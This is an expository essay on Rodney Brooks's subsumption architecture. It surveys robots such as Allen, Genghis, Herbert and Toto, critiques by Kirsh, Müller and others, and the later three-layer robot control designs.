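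The physical robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision, but Brooks added that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". Their speed matters because sonar made only one map a second in the 1985 code, and a person walking normally covers more than a metre in that time. The running time was also far shorter than the weeks or months of unattended operation that Brooks was aiming for. If "a few hours" means three, a robot that hit something once an hour on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of avoiding a collision.

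No one ran a robot of the older design through the same rooms for comparison, or counted how often Allen reached its goals. This was normal at the time. Brooks wrote that researchers in computer vision, robotics and artificial intelligence rarely did explicit experiments, and that their demonstration systems had no controls and produced very little quantitative data. He also accepted that performance was hard to evaluate in the newer style of robotics. Allen does show that separately built layers that communicate very little can produce a useful amount of behaviour, including recovery from some failures.

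### Tom and Jerry

One worry about Allen was that its simple modules relied on Lisp programs for geometry, and these programs needed much more computing power. In 1985 Brooks called this "the bug" in his idea of adding processors cheaply, and estimated that each module might need about 60 tiny processors for its spatial calculations. Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars, addressed the problem for small robots. *Creature Design with the Subsumption Architecture* (Connell, 1987) used a small, fast robot to argue that the architecture's constraints lead naturally to a very simple computational design.

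Flynn and Brooks report that infrared sensors replaced the cars' headlights and tail-lights, and that a single chip replaced the radio controller. According to Brooks, the chip had 256 logic gates and every data path in the program was one bit wide. Each car had three sensors at the front and one at the back, each detecting only whether something was closer than a preset distance. Four such sensors can produce only 16 combinations of readings, so a small fixed circuit can do what Feelforce did by arithmetic.

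The cars had three layers. The lowest avoided obstacles and stopped the car when something was close in front. This took more work than on Allen, because the cars were fast for the range of their sensors and needed an active braking scheme. The second layer made them wander. The third detected moving objects and drove towards them, suppressing the wandering during the chase. A car stayed slightly behind the object it was following because of the halt reflex in the lowest layer, although the following layer contained nothing about keeping a distance.

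The cars Tom and Jerry showed that these behaviours do not need a large computer. Their chip could run at only a few hundred cycles a second. The cars are weaker evidence about how to build something new, because the team compiled the program onto the chip by hand. Flynn and Brooks presented this as a step to take after the exploratory work on the larger machine is over and the design is finished and understood.

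### Genghis

Genghis, the six-legged robot with the prowl module, is about 35 centimetres long and weighs a kilogram. Each leg has one motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to raise and lower it. In *A Robot that Walks*, Brooks described building Genghis's control network in eight stages, with a working robot at the end of each.

| Stage | Modules added | Total | What the robot gained |
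|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing up | 2 per leg | 12 | Holds a standing position |
| 2. Simple walk | 3 per leg, 2 shared | 32 | Walks without sensing the ground |
| 3. Force balancing | 2 per leg | 44 | Eases off a leg that is pressing too hard |
| 4. Leg lifting | 1 per leg | 50 | Steps higher after a leg meets resistance |
| 5. Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Raises its front legs higher for obstacles it touches |
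| 6. Pitch stabilisation | 2 | 54 | Sags less when tilted steeply |
| 7. Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something moves nearby |
| 8. Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Follows a slow-walking person |

Most of the walking comes from reflexes within each leg. Whenever a leg goes up, one module swings it forward, and another then puts it down. A shared module, alpha balance, adds up how far forward all six legs are, counting backward positions as negative, and sends the legs commands to bring the sum to zero. If one leg swings forward by 20 degrees while the others point straight out, the sum is 20, so alpha balance keeps sending small backward commands until the other five have each moved back 4 degrees. These legs are on the ground, so the body moves forward. The raised leg does not move back because its own module suppresses the command.

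Finally, the other shared module starts the legs in turn. It can raise three legs together every 1.2 seconds, a gait that insects use, or one leg every 0.4 seconds. Replacing this module alone changes the gait.

No part of Genghis holds a model of its body. Brooks contrasted it with a design in which a central store records the robot's position and orientation, a path planner updates them, and the software turns each update into instructions for individual legs. Genghis has no such store even for a single leg, since different parts of the network control the leg's two motors. In the summary of his 1989 paper, Brooks called the networks "completely decentralized", which is slightly overstated because alpha balance and the gait module affect every leg and the robot could not walk without them. In the body of the paper, he wrote more accurately of "very limited central coordination".

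Brooks could run Genghis with its later modules switched off, which allowed something closer to an experiment than anything he had done with Allen. He had Genghis walk over a single obstacle 5 centimetres high and measured how much its tilt varied over 12 seconds. Force balancing reduced the standard deviation of front-to-back tilt by about 35 percent, and pitch stabilisation reduced it by a further 17 percent. Sideways tilt varied about 28 percent less with force balancing and stayed about the same after that. He gave one figure for each version on one obstacle, so it is hard to tell how much the results would differ from run to run. He reported figures only for steadiness, not for how high an obstacle Genghis could climb with or without stages 4 and 5, or how reliably it followed people.

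### Never altering a finished layer

Brooks reported that every new ability in Genghis was a pure addition and that the team never altered existing network structure once it was debugged. If a robot built this way misbehaves just after gaining a layer, the builder knows to look there first and can remove the layer to get back to a robot that worked. Brooks also said that debugging had not been a major difficulty, mainly because anyone watching a robot in the real world can see at once how it interacts with its surroundings.

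Stage 6 shows a drawback of the rule. Force balancing had a flaw: on a steep slope, the most heavily loaded legs would lift slightly, so the robot sagged and tilted further. A programmer working without the rule might have rewritten the force-balancing modules. Brooks instead added two modules that inhibit them when the tilt is large. The flawed modules are still in the network, so anyone adding a ninth stage has to understand both them and the modules that inhibit them. This is manageable with 57 modules, but the number of layers a builder can add this way turned out to be limited.

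Another limit of the rule is that it protects a layer's structure but not its behaviour. The leg-lifting modules in stage 4 write a new value into a register in stage 2, so legs that always lifted to the same height no longer do. In Allen's 1985 design, a module called Straighten turned the robot on the spot at the end of a journey and inhibited Collide's halt messages while doing so. Brooks reasoned that a robot turning in place could not run into anything. This seems right for a round robot, but the inhibition means that thorough testing of layer 0 by itself does not guarantee that its reflexes will work once other layers are in place. The builder has to test the whole robot again after each addition.

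Whoever builds the bottom layer has to guess what later layers will need. The Motor module in Allen's original layer 0 had an output reporting whether the robot was moving, which only layer 2 used, and Brooks wrote in the 1985 memo that he was "not completely happy" about it. By 1986 he had replaced Motor with Turn and Forward and changed the force rule. This did not strictly break his own rule, since the 1985 version had run only in simulation. The new Turn module still sends out a busy signal and wheel readings that only layer 2 uses. Layer 0 does use Forward's wheel readings, to reset Turn so that it will accept its next command.

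## Acting without a central model of the world

Allen avoided people and crossed rooms although no part of it held a full description of its surroundings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks turned this into a general principle: "the world is its own best model". As a model, the world is always up to date and complete, so a robot can get the information it needs by sensing the right things often enough.

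The fuller argument is in *Intelligence without Representation*, an essay that Brooks finished in 1987 and published in 1991. He gave four reasons for doing without a central model:

- A simple layer that reads its sensors often can react quickly.
- An unexpected change in the surroundings will probably disable some layers but not all of them, whereas one wrong assumption in a central model can spoil everything that relies on it.
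- Each layer needs to extract only the aspects of the world that matter to it.
- Each layer can keep checking its purpose against the world itself. It can drop a hopeless goal or exploit a lucky accident, and no other part has to keep a list of goals and choose among them.

Of the claimed advantages of acting without a central model, speed has the best evidence. Brooks reported that Allen performed better than the Stanford Cart on comparable tasks, with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. The comparison was informal, and he added that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's. Allen could dodge people, which Shakey could not have done, but it could not have pushed a particular box into a particular doorway as Shakey could.

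The argument about collapse holds only if the layers use different sensors. Allen's layers 0 and 1 both depended on the same sonar readings, so a smooth wall that bounced the sonar beam away from the robot would have been invisible to both.

### Three separate claims

The title of Brooks's essay "Intelligence without representation" led many readers to think that he rejected representation altogether. Three claims are easily confused: that a robot needs no central world model, that it needs no representation of the world at all, and that it needs no explicit goals. His robots provide stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

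The robots all support the claim that a robot can act without a central model of the world, at least for the tasks they performed. The closest thing to a central model in Allen was its sonar map, which lasted only until the next set of readings.

None of them supports the claim about representation, and Brooks did not defend it. He described Allen's repulsive forces as an "internal representation", and Allen kept a record of its position by adding up its wheel movements. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks called the criticism that he wanted no representation whatsoever "invalid". He had rejected the traditional kind, in which symbols stand one-to-one for objects that the system identifies and tracks over time, but had allowed partial models that serve a particular task.

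One acceptable alternative he cited was Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game. Pengi has a symbol for "the bee that is chasing me now" but none for a particular bee, such as bee number 27, so it doesn't matter whether the bee chasing it is the same one as two minutes ago. The symbol is useful because the right response depends on the chase, not on which bee is chasing. A game that required the player to remember individual bees would need more than this kind of symbol.

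Brooks wrote that he rejected explicit representations of goals within the machine, but Allen's third layer stored the position the robot was heading for, which looks like an explicit goal. Herbert, the second robot in the series, is a much better example of a machine without explicit goals.

### Herbert

Connell programmed the arm of Herbert, a robot built to wander around offices, find soda cans and bring them back to its starting point. Herbert had a laser scanner for spotting cans, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, and a compass. Connell's 1989 report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 behaviours spread over 24 small processors.

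Connell and his colleagues programmed Herbert to keep no information for longer than three seconds, and they allowed no behaviour to send a message to another. Each behaviour read some sensors and sent commands to a network that chose between the commands by fixed priorities. The behaviours could override each other there, but none of them received any data from the others.

Herbert therefore needed some other way to get the arm moving when the base had found a can. Connell used the physical state of the robot. Picking up a can from a table went roughly as follows:

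1. A behaviour connected to the laser scanner drives the base until the can is within the arm's reach, and then stops. It sends nothing to the arm.
2. A separate behaviour blocks all arm commands if the wheels have moved recently. Once they have been still for a while, the block lapses and the arm swings out.
3. The hand descends until switches in its fingertips touch something. It bounces up, moves forward and slightly down, and touches again, so it hops along the table top.
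4. Two infrared beams, which cross about 5 centimetres in front of the hand, detect the can. The hand rises until it clears the top of the can and then goes forward, so that the can passes between its fingers.
5. The can breaks another infrared beam, which runs from one finger to the other. One behaviour closes the hand, and another freezes the arm to give the slow fingers time to close.
6. Two more behaviours respond to the arm being still and away from its parking position. They lift the can and bring it back to the body.
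7. Another behaviour has been blocking the wheels because the arm was out. It stops doing so, and Herbert drives off.

Connell called this communicating through the world, and his maxim was "let the behavior be the interface". A conventional program would have corrected the camera image for distortion, calculated the can's coordinates, planned a path to it, and worked out the angle of each joint. Connell only had to work out which part of the scanner's view corresponded to the arm's reach. If the base stopped with a can in that region, the arm would find it. He needed only seven yes-or-no facts about the hand's position, such as whether it was beyond the far edge of its workspace.

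One benefit was that Herbert could accept a can from a person. When somebody held a can between Herbert's fingers, the can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm retracted, just as if the robot had found the can itself. A program that expected to find the can at the end of a planned sequence would have needed a special case for this. Herbert also coped with many kinds of cluttered desk without any description of them, and it could respond to something approaching while it worked because it had no outdated expectations.

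Communicating through the world also makes a system easier to extend. Three behaviours could stop the arm and two responded when it stopped, with no wires between any of the five. Connell pointed out that a new behaviour that needed to bring the arm back could do so by stopping it. Allen's layers, by contrast, depended on the internal wiring of the layers below.

The drawback is that a physical signal doesn't show what caused it. The robot's hand closed on anything that broke the beam, including a person's hand, so Connell relied on another behaviour that opened it if the person tried to shake it loose. The arm swung out whenever the wheels had been still for long enough, whether or not there was a can. The method works when every likely cause calls for the same response. An arm that has stopped moving has probably caught something, reached the edge of its workspace or got stuck, and in all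 three cases it makes sense to bring it back.

Herbert found its way home by the same method. Its navigation rules were of the form "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and it had one set for an open hand and another for a hand holding a can. The state of the hand therefore replaced a stored record that the robot was on its way back. If Herbert had dropped the can, the hand would have opened and the outward rules would have applied again at once.

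Brooks wrote that careful design of these rules meant that Herbert was "guaranteed, with reasonable reliability" to retrace its path. But a rule such as turning left after a southbound door gets a robot home only in a building with the right layout. The designers therefore did some of the work of a model before the robot was switched on, by putting some knowledge of the building into the rules. Herbert itself had no map and could not have revised the rules if somebody had blocked a corridor.

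Brooks reported some tens of successful trials of finding cans, more than 100 instances of picking them up, and many hours of navigation. Herbert did the whole task in one final demonstration. Its chips worked loose from their sockets every 15 minutes or less on average, which must have made long runs of the whole task difficult. There is decent evidence for the separate skills, though without failure rates, but very little evidence that they work together.

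### Simon's ant

To an observer, Herbert appeared to be planning paths and building maps. Brooks linked this to a 1969 argument by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, about an ant walking along a beach. The ant's path is complicated mostly because of the pebbles and ridges in its way, and the ant itself may be following a few simple rules.

Squirt, the smallest of the MIT robots, weighed about 50 grams, and its whole program took up 1,300 bytes. Its lower layer made it move in a spiral until it reached a dark place, where it stopped. When a sharp noise was followed by a few minutes of silence, the higher layer drove it towards where the noise had come from. The lower layer then took over again and moved it until it found darkness. Brooks reported that Squirt gravitated towards the centre of activity, although nothing in its program referred to such a place.

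Another program followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable vision routines whenever one failed. It chased a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. To an onlooker it was clearly following an object, but the program contained no notion of an object.

Brooks took the ant as a reason to build simple creatures first and to look for the source of their behaviour in how they interact with their surroundings. Simon had speculated that human behaviour might have the same source, but Brooks complained that within two pages Simon had reduced it to crypto-arithmetic, puzzles in which each letter of a sum stands for a digit. The complaint is partly fair, because an ant can sense its beach, whereas much of what guides a person through such a puzzle is in their memory or notes.

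The ant argument shows that complicated behaviour can come from a simple mechanism, but not that it always does. Testing whether a simple mechanism is enough requires tasks in which the surroundings do not contain the necessary information, such as finding the way to a place out of sight.

### Toto's map

The robot Toto, which Maja Mataric programmed in the behavior language, had a ring of twelve sonars and a compass. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990) describes its three layers. The lowest followed the edges of walls and furniture without collisions. The next recognised landmarks, such as a wall, a corridor or a patch of clutter, from the way the robot moved along them. The third built a map of the landmarks and used it to find routes.

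Toto's map consisted of identical small groups of augmented finite state machines, called nodes, that ran all the time, with no separate data file or program to read it. When Toto detected a landmark that matched none of the nodes already in use, a free node assigned itself to that landmark and linked itself to the neighbouring node. The nodes also tracked the robot's position by comparing what the landmark layer was detecting with predictions from their neighbours. A rough position estimate from the compass helped to distinguish places that looked alike.

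A person sent Toto somewhere by pressing a button on its panel, which activated the node for the goal. The activation spread from node to node along the links, adding up the distance.

Suppose Toto is at a wall and the goal is a corridor it has visited before. One route passes landmark A, with stretches of 4 and 6 metres. The other passes landmarks B and then C, with stretches of 3, 2 and 3 metres. The signal from the goal reaches A with a total of 6 and the wall with 10. By the other route, it reaches C with 3, B with 5 and the wall with 8. The wall's node therefore directs Toto to B, and B's node is already set to direct it on to C. If somebody steered Toto to A instead, A's node would direct it straight to the goal.

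So no part of Toto holds the whole route. Each node holds only the best next step from its own place, and the signal keeps spreading, so that step stays current. If Toto found a route blocked, it updated the map and looked for another. With two active goals, it went to the nearer one. Because all the nodes check the landmark at once, Toto took no longer to work out where it was on a large map than on a small one. The time to find a shortest route grew only in proportion to the size of the map. But the builder had to provide enough spare nodes in advance, because the architecture cannot create new ones while running.

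Mataric tested Toto in a cluttered office in more than 40 trials over two months, according to her later chapter, *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*. A marker fixed to the robot's base drew its path on a floor of one-foot tiles so that she could measure it. These measured trials were better evidence than Allen's few hours without a collision.

For Brooks, Toto showed that a system of this kind can make predictions, make plans and have goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. A sceptic could reply that Toto has a map, which is a world model, so Brooks had given up his point. There is something in this. The map is one connected structure, it describes more than the robot can currently sense, and the rest of the robot relies on it to find its way. It is even predictive, because a node expects a particular landmark to follow when the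 robot moves in a particular direction. (Richens and colleagues later proved a theorem about whether capable agents can avoid having such predictive information.)

But Toto's map isn't central in the way that Shakey's model was. Toto avoided obstacles, followed walls and recognised landmarks before Mataric added the map, and could still do so if the map was wrong. Only its route-finding depended on the map, whereas Shakey could not carry out its tasks at all without its model. Brooks's 1986 list of levels gave maps the same limited role. Herbert needed no map, but Toto supports only the narrower claim that a robot doesn't need a map for everything.

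Spreading a map over independent parts also limits what the robot can use it for. In a 2008 thesis, Conradt describes a robot whose map consists of similar independent nodes that communicate only with their neighbours. If three places form a loop, no node has access to all three. The map contains every path in the loop, and the robot can follow them, but nothing records that they form a loop. Such a map works very well for choosing which way to go from the current place. To count the loops or draw a floor plan, some part would have to collect information from all the nodes, and it would then begin to resemble a central model.

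### Kirsh's objection

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote a careful early reply to Brooks in 1987, before Toto. The paper, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's essay. In it, Kirsh interprets Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts.

Kirsh wrote about "concepts" rather than representations because, he noted, the messages on the wires in Brooks's robots vary with conditions in the world, and if that is enough for representation, the robots had representations. To have a concept, in Kirsh's sense, an agent must be able to pick out a property that different things share and combine it freely with other properties. Someone with the concept "red" can think that an apple, a door or a wall not yet painted might be red. One of Herbert's sensors could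 respond to a can, but Herbert could not think that the can might be on another table.

His argument has four premises:

1. Sensing is enough to control an activity only if the agent can perceive, from where it is, enough to choose an action that will not cause irreversible trouble later.
2. In some tasks the agent cannot perceive the necessary facts at the time, so it has to remember them or work them out.
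3. Such tasks make up a large part of human life.
4. Remembering and working out the facts in these tasks requires concepts.

If all four are true, no amount of extra sensing and layering will produce most of what people do.

Kirsh granted that the first premise could take Brooks a long way. His example was a jigsaw puzzle, which requires a lot of looking but hardly any thought. The shapes of the gap and the piece determine whether the piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils another, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. With practice, a player quickly spots the feature that distinguishes the right piece. Kirsh thought there might be far more tasks like this than anyone had expected.

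For the second premise, he listed five kinds of task in which the surroundings do not supply enough information:

- Dealing with other agents, which often means predicting what they will do and how they will interpret one's own actions.
- Preparing for events beyond the range of the senses, such as avoiding a future danger.
- Following a recipe or taking advice, which usually describes the situation from nobody's point of view in particular. The listener has to translate it into "in front of me" and "to my left".
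- Solving problems such as how much paper a parcel needs, or how to rearrange a refrigerator to make room for a pot.
- Creative activities such as conversation, music and mime, in which the surroundings do not dictate what comes next.

Kirsh's example for the third premise was making tea for guests. Pouring and stirring could work the way Herbert's arm did. But the host must also have enough cups and biscuits for the number of guests, and must stack the tray so that it will survive the trip to the parlour, which a single glance at the tray cannot confirm. Brooks could reply that people do much of this by habit, and in *Intelligence Without Reason* he maintained that most daily life is routine activity rather than problem-solving. Neither had a way to count abilities, and Kirsh conceded in his conclusion that the answer to the 97 percent question depends on how one counts them.

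The fourth premise is the weakest. Toto remembered places it could not see and chose between routes to them, so its behaviour was not controlled by the current situation alone. Yet it had nothing Kirsh would call a concept, because its nodes could not combine their contents into new thoughts. Kirsh accepted that linked finite state machines might cope with a simple future, but he expected them to fail when the future branches in complicated ways, with some possibilities favouring one action and some another. An agent then has to weigh everything together, and he did not see how it could do that without the simplification that concepts provide. Toto worked in a small, stable office and had one kind of decision to make, so it does not show whether an agent without concepts could handle a more complicated future.

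Kirsh also made arguments from perception, learning and control, and Herbert partly tests some of them. Kirsh argued that a robot that grasped cans by looking for a red streak would have to start again with coffee cups. Herbert's hand avoided this problem because it closed on anything that came between its fingers. But it was general only because it ignored the differences between objects, and a full cup must be handled more carefully than an empty can. Kirsh thought that a table matching objects to grips would quickly become unmanageable. Distinguishing 50 shapes and five grades each of hardness, smoothness and weight would already take 6,250 entries. He concluded that the robot would do better to calculate properties such as the centre of mass. These are representations, though Kirsh did not count them as concepts.

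Kirsh's argument about recovering from failure was stronger. A radio repairer who has tried the standard fixes can reason about how the radio works and think of a new one. Kirsh expected a robot like Brooks's to have only a few fixes to try, and when Herbert's arm got stuck, its main response was to give up and bring the arm home. This was sensible for collecting cans, because the robot could always look for another, but giving up would not get a radio repaired.

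Brooks gave general answers to objections of this type in his papers of 1990 and 1991. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he called it a fallacy to conclude from "it can't do X" that the older approach must be right. He pointed out that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that an elephant has an intelligence worth studying although it doesn't play chess. This is a fair defence of a young research programme, but it does not answer Kirsh, who gave reasons why certain tasks need something the robots lack. Kirsh also did not want to return to the old approach unchanged, since he thought artificial intelligence could benefit substantially from more attention to perception.

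Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and survive in a changing world. Kirsh argued that their rapid appearance might instead show how powerful concepts are, because language lets people store precise facts and pass them on, and culture transmits information much faster than genes do. Brooks had considered a version of this reply, and answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was true of moving around a room in 1990, but the dispute was about more advanced abilities, such as reasoning and language.

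Brooks's best answer concerns how people store what they know. *Intelligence Without Reason* describes a brain-damaged patient known as TOB who, when shown a picture of a dolphin, could talk about where it lived and how people trained it. When asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. This is difficult to explain if the brain keeps its knowledge of dolphins in one store that every other part consults. The case counts against a central model but not against concepts, and Kirsh had said that concepts might not need anything resembling symbols inside the machine. Kirsh and Brooks could both be right if concepts exist but no single part of the mind holds them all. Brooks hoped that thought would simply emerge as robots dealt with more complex worlds, but that hope is not yet supported by an argument.

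### Representation or central control

Müller's *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007) argues that the dispute over representation was a distraction. He lists six features of Brooks's programme: layers, a body, a place in the world, emergent intelligence, no representation and no central control. Every robot has a body and a place in the world, so these two features do not distinguish Brooks's robots from Shakey. Müller concludes that, apart from the practical advice to start with complete agents, the programme's only distinctive idea is the rejection of central control.

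Müller's argument about representation depends on who a symbol represents something for. At a club in Melbourne, a rock hangs from a tree beside a sign explaining that if the rock is wet it is raining, and if it is swinging it is windy. The rock carries information for people who can read the sign, but not for itself. Müller thinks the same is true of the symbols in traditional artificial intelligence. A statement in Shakey's memory that a box is in a certain room means something to the programmers, who use it to understand the program. To Shakey, it is just a pattern that causes other patterns. He concludes that Shakey had no more representation, in any interesting sense, than Herbert did.

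A defender of Shakey could object that its camera routines updated the statement and its planner acted on it, which gives the statement a function inside the machine as well as a meaning for its programmers. Müller leaves open whether such functions are enough for genuine representation. If they are, the running total that tracked Allen's position qualifies too, and the two designs still come out equal. His conclusion therefore does not depend on settling that philosophical question. (He is less reliable on the engineering. He writes that each layer in Allen became active only when the one below it was not busy, which is true at most of the exploring layer.)

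But the designs, though equal in this sense, are not equivalent for a builder. Any routine in Shakey could read the statement about the box, combine it with others and use it for a purpose its author had not thought of. Other parts of Herbert could use the broken beam between its fingers only by sensing the same thing again. Shakey's statement could also become false without any change inside the robot, whereas the beam is broken only while something is there. Whether a builder should prefer a stored statement or a fresh reading depends on how much work each reading takes and whether the fact is there to be read. The same considerations apply to whether a program should re-read a file.

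Müller lists abilities that seem hard to achieve without central control: recognising objects, combining several senses, planning, pursuing goals, counterfactual thinking, memory, language and consciousness. Brooks believed that Toto had shown planning and goals to be possible, and Connell had a partial solution for combining senses. He let separate behaviours use separate sensors and gave one behaviour priority. For example, the behaviour that kept Herbert's fingers from jamming into the table took precedence over the one that backed the hand away from a wall, so he never had to calibrate the two sets of readings against each other. This works when the two senses call for different actions. It does not help when a robot needs both senses to identify a single object, and in 1990 Brooks listed that case among the problems his approach still had to solve.

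Müller thinks the case for central control is weaker than it looks for most of the other abilities, because it depends on the assumption that an intelligent agent must have a central part that handles representations. His one firm exception is consciousness. He argues that a conscious agent needs central control because it needs a self that perceives and decides, although he admits that this is "really a tautological remark".

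## Where the layers stopped scaling, and what followed

By 1987 Brooks's group had run three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. Genghis later went through eight stages, but most of them refined the same walk. In 1990 Brooks listed problems his approach had to solve soon. The first was how to combine many behaviours, "e.g. more than a dozen", so that they would cooperate. He thought the answer would affect whether the approach could handle larger tasks even in principle.

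Connell had fitted more than 40 behaviours into Herbert, so a dozen was not a hard limit. But adding behaviours is difficult because any two may send conflicting commands. A builder with 12 behaviours has 66 pairs to check, and one with 24 has 276, including the many that are harmless because they drive different motors. In 1990 people still did all of this by hand.

### Faults in the wiring

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whose 1991 critique Gat quotes, had experimented with the architecture and complained mainly that it was not modular enough. Because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, a builder cannot design the layers independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

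In Allen, changing layer 0 can make layer 1 worse, because layer 1's Avoid module steers by the force that layer 0 computes. Suppose a builder finds that layer 0 reacts too much to distant objects and returns to the 1985 rule, under which the force falls with the fifth power of distance. Layer 0 now behaves better, but the wandering robot starts to bend its path around an obstacle much later than before, although nobody changed layer 1. Brooks's rule against altering a finished layer prevents such problems, but it also preserves the bottom layer's mistakes.

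The behavior language solved part of this problem. It let behaviours connect only at declared inputs and outputs, so a builder could safely rearrange a behaviour's internals. The language would not have helped in the example, because the force would be a declared output and only its values would have changed. Brooks proposed reducing or even eliminating direct messages between behaviours and letting the behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts.

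Subsumption also handles conflicting goals poorly. A suppressing message replaces another message completely, so the junction has no information about which other commands the losing module would have accepted. Suppose one behaviour steers a robot towards a door and another keeps it away from a person. Each could instead score three headings from 0 to 1.

| Heading | Reaching the door | Keeping away from the person | Sum |
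|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 degrees right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 90 degrees right | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Under suppression, each behaviour sends only its preferred heading, so the robot either drives at the person or turns away from the door, and never takes a middle course that would suit both behaviours. Allen's Avoid module could compromise only because Brooks had programmed it to add forces. Junctions also act on separate wires, so if a higher layer overrides the steering but not the speed, the robot takes a sharp turn at a speed that another layer set for a straight corridor.

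It is less clear how much this fault matters. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, reviews tests in which a simulated animal had to eat, keep warm, sleep at home at night, avoid two kinds of predator and mate as often as possible. Toby Tyrrell, who built the simulation, used it in 1993 to compare several ways of choosing actions, in runs of up to ten simulated days with thousands of decisions a day. One method, which he credited to Rosenblatt and Payton, kept every behaviour active and combined all their preferences at the end. It did significantly better than the best design in which one winning branch of a hierarchy chose the action.

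Bryson later tested a design of her own in the same simulation, with strict priorities among a handful of top-level goals. It significantly outperformed Tyrrell's, although his result had seemed to favour compromise. She argued that a design simple enough for a programmer to tune well gains more from that simplicity than it loses by not compromising between goals. She was testing her own system, but she used Tyrrell's code and his measure of success. Strict priority is therefore probably not what kept the control systems of subsumption robots small. Tyrrell also tested a design with no ranking, a network by Pattie Maes in which behaviours pass activation to one another. He found that it tended to "dither" between courses of action and did worse than every hierarchical design he tried.

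The third fault is that the builder fixes the robot's goals in the wiring. Herbert collected soda cans, and getting it to bring a cup to another room would have required new rules for grasping and navigation. Toto was a little more flexible, because a person could choose its destination by pressing a button, but it could only go to places. Ian Horswill's tour-giving robot Polly used variables that the whole program could read to store its current destination, whether it was giving a tour and where the tour had begun. Bryson writes that later users of the architecture generally ignored its strict limits on stored data. She also corrects Maes's claim that a subsumption robot can have only one goal. It can have several, but their order is fixed, which she thinks is rigid enough for the criticism to stand.

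Gat thought Herbert marked the limit of what the architecture could do. In 1998 he wrote that no later robot built with it had matched Herbert, and that there was no record of Herbert ever completing its whole task flawlessly. But some of the unreliability came from chips working loose in their sockets rather than from the architecture, and Gat was promoting a rival design. The stronger evidence is that researchers stopped trying. According to Bryson, few people ever kept strictly to subsumption, and most roboticists, even in Brooks's own laboratory, preferred to develop their own approaches.

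Herbert also had a problem that more reliable hardware would not have fixed. Bryson reports that when the arm reached for a can, it blocked the camera's view of the can. The search behaviour would then take over from the grasping behaviour, so Herbert could never have finished picking up the can. A timer fixed this by keeping the other behaviours switched off during the grasp. Bryson presents this as the origin of timers in the architecture, which seems doubtful, since Brooks's modules could already wait for a set time in 1986. Still, it shows that a robot can need a short memory when its own action hides the object it is acting on.

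### Three layers sorted by speed

Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, was one of the first robots to depart from Brooks's way of connecting layers. It measured 30 by 20 centimetres and ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors a year later. In both robots, the upper layers sent the lower ones input or advice, such as a direction to head in, instead of suppressing their results. The lower layers then worked out how to follow it. Gat reports that both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing, but concedes that Herbert had the harder job because it found its cans by vision.

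Tooth and Rocky III still had the problem of fixed goals, since changing their task meant rewriting their program. At about the same time, three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at the same solution. Connell led one of them, and he kept subsumption for the middle part of his system. Another group was Gat's, whose version was called ATLANTIS. The third was Peter Bonasso's, which developed into a system called 3T. All three designs have these parts, running as separate processes:

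- The controller contains fast loops from sensors to motors, such as following a wall. Each loop must finish its computation within a short fixed time and should store almost nothing. It does not have to succeed every time, but it must detect when it has failed.
- The sequencer chooses which loop should run now and gives it settings, such as a heading. It remembers what has happened so far, including which attempts have failed, but does not search through possible futures.
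- The deliberator does slow work such as planning a route. The sequencer may switch loops several times while the deliberator is still computing.

Gat justified using three layers by the kind of information each one stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores memories of the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. Separating them limits the harm from stale information without discarding everything the robot has stored. But Gat described the scheme as a summary of what had worked, with no theory behind it. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change, so in a slow enough world the controller could include a planner, which would make the design equivalent to the older sense-plan-act approach.

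His example was Alfred, a cylindrical robot with twelve sonars, which competed in two events at a 1993 robot contest. A safety routine in its controller ran constantly. It slowed the robot after a single sonar reading of an obstacle but sped it up again only after a run of clear readings, so a few missed echoes did little harm. If an obstacle was slightly to one side, the controller turned the robot the other way. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a direction and left the decision to the sequencer, which turned the robot one way and then the other, through growing angles, until it could move forward. Allen had frozen in the same situation when its forces cancelled, and its third layer got it moving again by choosing a new goal.

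The second event required Alfred to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but was not given its starting position. It found a wall, followed it and recorded each turn. After every turn, the deliberator compared the record with the map, until only one place fitted. Then the robot searched the possible locations of the coffeepot in order and planned a path to the delivery point. It had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so somebody had to tell it when one was near. Even so, Alfred was the only robot to complete the event. It came second in the other event, escaping from a cluttered office. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days, and the planning was simple exhaustive search. Most of the reliability came from the two lower parts, and the same controller served both events.

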